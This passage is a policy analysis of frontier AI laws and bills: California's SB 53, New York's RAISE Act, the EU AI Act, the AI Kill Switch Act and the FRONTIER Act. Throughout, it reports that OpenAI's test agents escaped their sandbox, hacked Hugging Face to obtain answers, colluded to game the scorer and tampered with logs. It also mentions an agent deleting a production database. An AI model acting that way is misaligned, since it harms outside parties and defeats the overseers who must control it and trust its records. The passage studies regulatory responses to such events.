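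The company must then follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments few and vague, since those are harder to violate. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

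The other duties are mostly about disclosure:

- When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The public does not see these.
- It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, though there is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

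Smaller companies that train a frontier model must publish a basic report and report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. The maximum penalty is a million dollars, just 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

The whistleblower rules are stronger. A company may not punish covered employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The act does not protect disclosures to the press. In court, an employee must show that the disclosure contributed to their punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of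 critical incidents. An engineer who noticed something alarming while training a model might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Which incidents count

The incident rules failed their first big test. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. The reason is in the definitions. A developer has to report four kinds of incident:

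1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

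The hack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth could plausibly apply, and the developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased. The law is meant to give early warning of catastrophes, but it mostly requires reports after somebody has been hurt.

Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act has already copied SB 53's drafting, including its four categories of incident. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident under the RAISE Act, compared with 15 days in California, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. But if the RAISE Act had been in force in July, OpenAI could have made the same argument that it had nothing to report.

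New York can fix this without a new law. Its act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, that can write rules adding reporting and publication requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives reports. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions in California's act by January 1, 2027, but its review covers which models and developers count, not which incidents do.

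### The EU's rules

The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and intrusion. The 10^25 threshold for this tier is also the threshold for the pause in Sanders's superintelligence bill. The Commission can also place models below the threshold in this tier.

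Most leading American developers follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, that spells out these duties. Under its safety chapter, a company writes a framework and sends it to the AI Office, then sends a report on each model. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Unlike California's definition of an incident, the code's definition includes serious breaches in which nobody is hurt. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

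The EU has recently postponed the AI Act's rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2, 2028. It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, though models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The office has also opened channels for public complaints and for confidential reports from people who work with AI providers. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

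### Can any of these laws stop a model?

None of the three laws lets a government stop a company from training a model, and the California and New York laws don't let the state stop a release either. Under California's SB 53, a developer could truthfully report that its model might help someone make a biological weapon and release it the same day, if the developer's own framework allowed that. Other laws might still make this unwise.

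The RAISE Act comes closest to a licence on paper. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the new office's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact details, but the act gives officials no power to refuse it on safety grounds. A company that didn't file would owe $1,000 a day plus its unpaid share.

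The European Commission can evaluate AI models before release and restrict their access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model already on sale. Companies do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so officials must find a problem before they can intervene. They get some warning, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends.

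The power has two other limits. A company that lost the European market could still train the model and sell it elsewhere. The AI Act also generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and companies could use this exemption to contest an early intervention. A power over sales therefore comes too late for people who fear what a model might do inside the laboratory. Agents escaped from OpenAI during this kind of pre-market testing.

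### Enforcement so far

The EU acted first. On August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post, and had urged the office to be more active. By October, Euronews was describing incidents at AI laboratories as the rules' first enforcement test (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission has not announced a fine.

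Nobody outside the California government knows how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is due from January 1, 2027. New York's first summary will follow a year later.

Outsiders have therefore had to look for breaches in what companies publish. In February 2026 an AI watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). In September another watchdog complaint, from the Midas Project, concerned OpenAI's Astra models. The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The act was written to punish this kind of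 failure, but only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and no fine under SB 53 is publicly known.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, but mainly under older laws. He opened an investigation in September 2026, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, and filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit is based on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a whole community shares. The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the same two laws and not SB 53.

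The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. These are allegations, but the figure of 80 is notable because it came from an investigation rather than the reporting system California had set up the year before. The public can't tell whether OpenAI reported any of the 80 incidents under SB 53.

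The older laws have one big advantage over SB 53, which punishes breaches of its safety rules only with fines. Under the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law, a judge can order a company to change what it does. Bonta wants such an order, along with any profits from the alleged violations (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In principle, the order could restrict how OpenAI trains and tests its models. That would be the closest California has come to stopping frontier development, but it would happen only after a breach and a long court case.

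The Unfair Competition Law allows a modest fine of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation. By comparison, 80 unreported incidents could have cost the company up to $80 million under SB 53 if that law's definition had covered them.

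OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. In a second lawsuit from the same month, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups, including the Alliance for Secure AI, sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which allows some private lawsuits, whereas only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties. If they win, a judge could require the five frontier developers to meet safety duties that Wiener could not get the governor to sign into law.

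## The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would let the US government order a company to switch off an AI model, which California and New York cannot do under their new laws. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The sponsors present the bill as a response to the break-in, though its wording may not cover what happened.

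### Which systems and companies

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has two main tests for coverage. The system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices to develop. Its operator must offer it to others, for example as a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. Organisations that run or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

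The amount of compute allowed under a cost-based threshold depends on prices. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours. At the computing rate given in MIRI's treaty proposal, that comes to about 2×10^26 FLOP, or twice California's threshold. If rents halved, a developer could use twice as much compute and still not be covered by the bill. The Department of Homeland Security could correct for this, because it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

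### Duties, orders and fines

The department would also have 90 days to write rules on shutdown. Each company would have to keep a working way to stop a model's output, cut off its users, suspend a risky account and shut the system down completely. The department would have to consider milder steps too, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

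A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. There are four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage.
- A system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
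- There is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires that someone was harmed, so the department should hear about more near misses than California does under SB 53.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether an incident had occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. If so, the Homeland Security Secretary could order the company to respond in proportion to the danger, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to keep the model's files and activity records for investigators, and the Department of Homeland Security would have to check that the company had obeyed, with a site visit if necessary.

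Violators would face fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so even the lower fine could exceed that.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Fortune (2026) reports that the test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most powerful public model, and a stronger unreleased one. OpenAI had removed the safeguards that might normally limit their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in sealed environments without internet access. They escaped, worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions to the test, and broke into its systems.

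*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents were involved between July 7 and July 13. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating. They also tried to tamper with the logs. According to METR's full report (August 2026), about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they seemed more interested in how the test was scored than in stealing the answers.

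Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, gives a simpler version, in which a model broke out to find the answer key and "was just trying to finish its homework". On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a high score, not to harm it.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agent was responsible for the intrusion, which Hugging Face had announced the week before without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also got into outside systems during tests.

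### Would the bill have covered the break-in?

Both models probably pass the cost test, since they were among the most advanced in the world. The revenue test is less clear, though Congress could clarify it with one more sentence. A company must offer "such technology" to others and have earned $500 million from it the year before. If "such technology" means one particular model, the unreleased model fails because OpenAI had never sold it. Any new model would also fail, because a model released this year earned nothing last year, and the drafters are unlikely to have wanted that. If the phrase means all of a company's large models together, OpenAI qualifies through the ones it already sells, and it would need a shutdown switch for unreleased models as well. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems that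 a company offers to third parties.

A bigger obstacle is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The exclusion makes sense because testers try to provoke models into misbehaving, and a company that had to report every success and risk a shutdown order each time would have a reason to test less. But OpenAI said that the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation", so it could argue that it had nothing to report.

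The government could reply that the agents were no longer in a test once they left the sandbox. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments. OpenAI probably has the better argument on the wording alone.

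If a court disagreed, the rest would be fairly easy to show. OpenAI might argue that it had asked for hacking and high scores, so only the agents' methods were unintended. But the bill's examples of lost control include a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission or subverts a monitoring mechanism. Tampering with logs could also count as concealment. Proof of $100 million in damage would be unnecessary, because the bill requires only one kind of incident.

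The department could not close this gap by itself. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that would write the rules, would determine which incidents count. But the bill's text lets it redefine only which companies and systems are covered, so Congress would have to change the exclusion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Moran introduced in June, might help because it also covers serious harm prevented by luck rather than by the developer's safeguards. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

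Even with better wording, the 15-day reporting deadline would have made little difference in July. OpenAI disclosed the incident 14 days after the start of the period that METR and Redwood investigated, and eight days after its end. A report filed on the last permitted day would have reached the department after the attack was over. To stop the agents while they were active, someone at OpenAI would have had to notice them and either intervene or call the department immediately.

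The sponsors say the bill also addresses the problems behind the June export-control order against Anthropic. That order came after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5. But the bill would let the secretary issue an order only after a covered incident. Finding a weakness in a model's safeguards is different from the model resisting shutdown or pursuing a goal of its own, and the researchers' work may count as structured testing. In the same situation, the government would probably have to use export law again.

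### Can companies stop a model quickly?

The technical demand looks achievable for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic showed in June that it could withdraw two models from all its users. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company built this system after the break-in.

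Thirty-five seconds is quick enough for most emergencies, but it is counted from the halt order. The agents in July were active for about a week. In a similar case, most of the delay would come from noticing the problem and deciding how to respond, and the bill does little to speed up either. A switch also works only on copies that the developer controls. If a model obtained its own files and copied them to somebody else's computer, shutting down the original would not stop the copy. The bill does treat a model's unauthorised access to its own files as a loss of control, so officials might get some warning.

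The bill requires a switch that would stop a model from running, but not one that would stop training. Lieu told CNBC that "we don't slow down how they build their models". A company could therefore shut down a dangerous model and continue training its successor. Automated AI research involves running a model, so an order could slow it, but only at a company that had already had an incident.

Shutdowns would also hurt customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of keeping businesses running if the model they depend on is shut down. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules, and customers might be able to use an earlier version during a shutdown, unless it had the same flaw. But officials will be less willing to switch off a model the more widely people rely on it, and the most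 capable models are likely to have the most users.

### Models that nobody can recall

None of this works for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because each copy runs on its owner's machine, where the developer can't reach it. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Ted Lieu's office, quotes Lieu calling this "a difficult problem" and explaining that the bill as written would not affect such models. The department would have to consider how companies release their model files when it updated the definitions, so it could try to cover open-weight developers later. Those developers could then switch off the versions they host, but not the downloaded copies.

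The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For hacking, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

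If that gap holds, by about February 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Shutting down a closed model would therefore give the government a few months before the same ability became widely available. That could be very useful if software companies spent the time fixing the weaknesses the model had exposed. To keep the ability from spreading at all, a government would have to act before developers published their models, and the leading developers of downloadable models are in China.

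Restricting open-weight models would also take them away from defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines to help counter the July intrusion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Lieu and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew opposite lessons from the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Delangue as saying that AI safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

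### Who would hold the switch

The main political objection is that the bill gives the government too much power. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* on the conservative site Townhall, warns in the headline that officials could shut down AI "on a whim". The warning is exaggerated, because the secretary would have to find that an incident had occurred, consult two other officials and choose a proportionate response.

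But these limits are looser than they look. The bill sets no minimum level of harm for a loss of control. In April, Lieu recounts, an AI agent deleted a software company's entire production database, which might qualify if the agent ran on a large enough model. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but the request would not suspend it. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no limit on how long an order can last, and an administration with a grudge against a company could do it a lot of damage before a judge ruled.

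Lieu responds that the government already shuts down models, but with worse tools. In June, it "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" that offered no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. The bill would provide milder options and a way to go to court. Lieu also compares the bill to regulators' existing powers to recall contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars.

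This is a good argument for having a procedure. It would be stronger if the bill required officials to use that procedure, but the export powers would remain, and an administration could go back to them whenever the new procedure was inconvenient. An expiry date on each order and a guaranteed early hearing would answer the objection better, and the government could still act quickly in an emergency.

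Foreign governments also have reason to worry, because their citizens and companies use American models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, which a law with that name would make harder.

### Support from opposite directions

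ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, endorsed the bill as a first step. In a statement included in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Ted Lieu's office, ControlAI's US executive director, Connor Leahy, called the bill "a great step in the right direction" and said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction. The same page quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who expects the bill to be "the braking system that lets American AI accelerate". Moran also thinks AI should keep advancing.

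Groups that disagree about a pause can all support the bill because it leaves that question open. It would help ControlAI by establishing that the government may order a company to stop running a model, and by giving officials practice at checking compliance. Either would make a later ban easier to enforce. People who want faster development would benefit from customers trusting the product more. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability.

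### Prospects

The bill has not left the House Homeland Security Committee. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists 12 cosponsors as of October 19, of whom only Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida are Republicans. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. Both chambers, still under Republican control, would have less than a month to act. The Trump administration argues that heavy restrictions could make American AI companies less competitive. Congress could add the act to its annual defence bill, but the push to include AI measures there has focused on chip exports to China.

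If the bill lapses, its sponsors can reintroduce it in a friendlier House. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They have also elected Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post in the House. President Trump could still veto the bill, a point Londono (2026) makes about AI legislation in general in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, and only two Republicans support the bill so far.

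## Federal bills for testing and audits

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, would mostly apply after something had gone wrong. The same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which is meant to find the danger earlier. It would make AI companies publish their safety plans, report incidents and let outsiders check their work. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, it would also let the government halt the training of a model.

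### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on June 4, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft had 45 sections, some on subjects far from frontier safety, such as AI lessons in schools. It traded an override of state AI laws for federal oversight. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would help with the override, and Trahan wanted oversight, which she considered urgent because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the result a true compromise, meaning that "everyone hates it".

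Bullock, who studies AI law, thought the draft's safety rules were the best yet proposed at the federal level, but advised Congress not to pass it. For three years, the draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No earlier federal law uses that phrase, so nobody could say how much state law the draft would override. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating".

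In July the sponsors introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill. They narrowed the override of state law and added the power to stop a model. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft, now supported the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan. But the sponsors dropped the draft's whistleblower section. Bullock had called that section weak because it protected only employees who reported violations of the law, and many dangerous things a laboratory might do are legal. The July bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, but does not stop a company from firing an employee who does so.

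### What companies would have to do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
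| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; send officials a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

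The top tier would contain roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Because a company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test, a laboratory that raised $20 billion to build superintelligence but sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier. It would not need a safety framework or an audit, and if it never released a model, it would not have to publish model reports either.

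A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The reviews would take account of better algorithms, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold.

Many of the duties come almost word for word from the California and New York laws. The biggest difference is that federal officials would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks, whereas California lets each company decide what to promise. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a minimal framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. Federal officials could require more than that. Bullock also argues that serious AI regulation will eventually be federal, and that an agency can't acquire the necessary expertise during a crisis.

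### Auditors and verifiers

The bill provides for two kinds of outside checks. One is a yearly audit of whether a company has followed its own framework. This is close to ordinary auditing, and someone who understood the company's procedures could do much of it without being able to measure a model's capabilities. The company could require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid note-taking, but it could not tie the auditor's pay to the result.

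The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a company expects $200 billion of benefits from a model, and the verifier thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that it will cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $150 billion, so on a straightforward reading the model passes. If the verifier thinks the chance is 25 per cent, the model fails. No existing test can reliably tell 15 per cent from 25, and the company supplying the forecast of benefits has a strong incentive to make it large. The standard also lets gains to one group offset deaths in another, which regulators of aircraft or medicines would find hard to defend to the public.

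A verifier who found a weakness would recommend a remedy. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do in response, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that was adequate. Bullock complained that the June draft did not clearly require companies to act on the advice. The July bill still lacks a clear penalty for a company that replies on time but changes little. Officials would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Those rules may fix this, but a company could challenge any that went beyond the statute.

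### Incidents

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules are better than those in the laws and bills discussed so far. California's law generally counts a loss of control only if somebody is hurt, and the Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" of a model as an incident without requiring injury or excluding tests. Under the Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours of learning enough to suspect it. The same would apply to many of the 80-odd times that OpenAI told California's investigators it had lost control of agents. Each day of delay could have cost the company up to $1 million per incident.

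However, the bill does not define loss of control. An agent that ignores one instruction might qualify, and companies will want a narrower reading. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different AI framework, points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

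### The power to stop a model

Under section 8 of the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier who found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The process would run as follows:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
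2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. To keep the restrictions, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Except on constitutional grounds, no court can touch a provisional one before then.

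An order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by renaming the model. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

These terms answer several objections to the Kill Switch Act. Orders expire, and companies get an early hearing. The procedure is also exclusive, so nobody in the federal government, including the President, could use another law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The improvised export order against Anthropic in June would have been unenforceable if it was issued on that ground. An administration could still use another law by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

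The power may be wider than the bill's sponsors intend. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" chance that a model will contribute to a disaster. Under a literal reading, any model that carries such a chance today presents an imminent risk, even if the disaster is years away. A secretary who believed that every frontier model carried such a chance could impose a national pause by ordering each developer to stop training and renewing the orders every 90 days, though nobody has advertised the bill as a pause. A court might well object that this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant. Congress should clarify the wording, since a hostile secretary could also use it against a single company.

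### From disclosure to a veto

The rival proposals differ mainly in how much power they give the government over a model it thinks is dangerous. They are listed here from weakest to strongest:

- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. It binds companies only to their word, and officials cannot fine a company for breaking it. Two older routes could give the promises some force. A company that advertised a promise it was not keeping might face a suit for deceiving customers, and one that copied the promise into its safety framework would have to honour it under California's law. Bullock notes that the White House had already ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release.
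- Ted Lieu, the author of the Kill Switch Act, is drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", as Broadband Breakfast reports. There is no text yet, but the description puts it near the disclosure end, and his other bill supplies the power to shut a model down.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A company that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill requires companies to take part, but it does not set a pass mark.
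- Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, would let the government block a model, but only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill in Congress.
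- The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first and go to court later.
- In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for testing frontier models as aviation regulators test aircraft. An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design, so a rule that followed aviation closely would keep every model off the market until it passed. The licensing in Sanders's superintelligence bill is the nearest thing in Congress.

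Anthropic's draft is much weaker than aviation regulation, which its chief executive had used as an analogy four months earlier. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its aircraft is safe, whereas the draft would require the government to show that a model was dangerous. That difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be with a new model. Going to court first may also take too long, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were active for only about a week.

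The FRONTIER Act also permits release by default. A company must publish its risk assessments by the time it releases a model, but it doesn't have to wait for anyone to approve them. People who want a pause will see this as the bill's main defect, but for those who worry about officials blocking useful products out of caution, it is a reason to prefer the bill to licensing.

### The fight over state laws

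The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reports or disclosure about catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws, such as the consumer-protection law behind California's suit against OpenAI.

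Bullock had recommended a similar bargain in place of the June draft, with federal audits and reporting rules replacing only their state equivalents. But the July override has no end date, whereas the June one would have expired after three years. States would also lose their powers as soon as the bill became law, because it sets no later date for the override to start. Companies would then have a year to publish federal safety frameworks, and officials would have six months to set up incident reporting. In the meantime, nobody could enforce the state versions of those duties.

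Industry groups say fifty sets of rules would slow the adoption of AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that the federal budget would be about $600 billion better off by 2035 if Congress overrode the states' AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which 131 were enacted in 2025. The FRONTIER Act is aimed at only three frontier safety statutes, so the estimate is weak evidence of this bill's effects.

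The administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that existing federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the President nor the commission has that authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Colorado replaced its law with a milder one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The legal question therefore remains open, so both sides have a reason to want a federal statute.

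On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released a new summary that changed the override into a federal floor, so that it would displace only state laws less protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that makes federal standards a ceiling.

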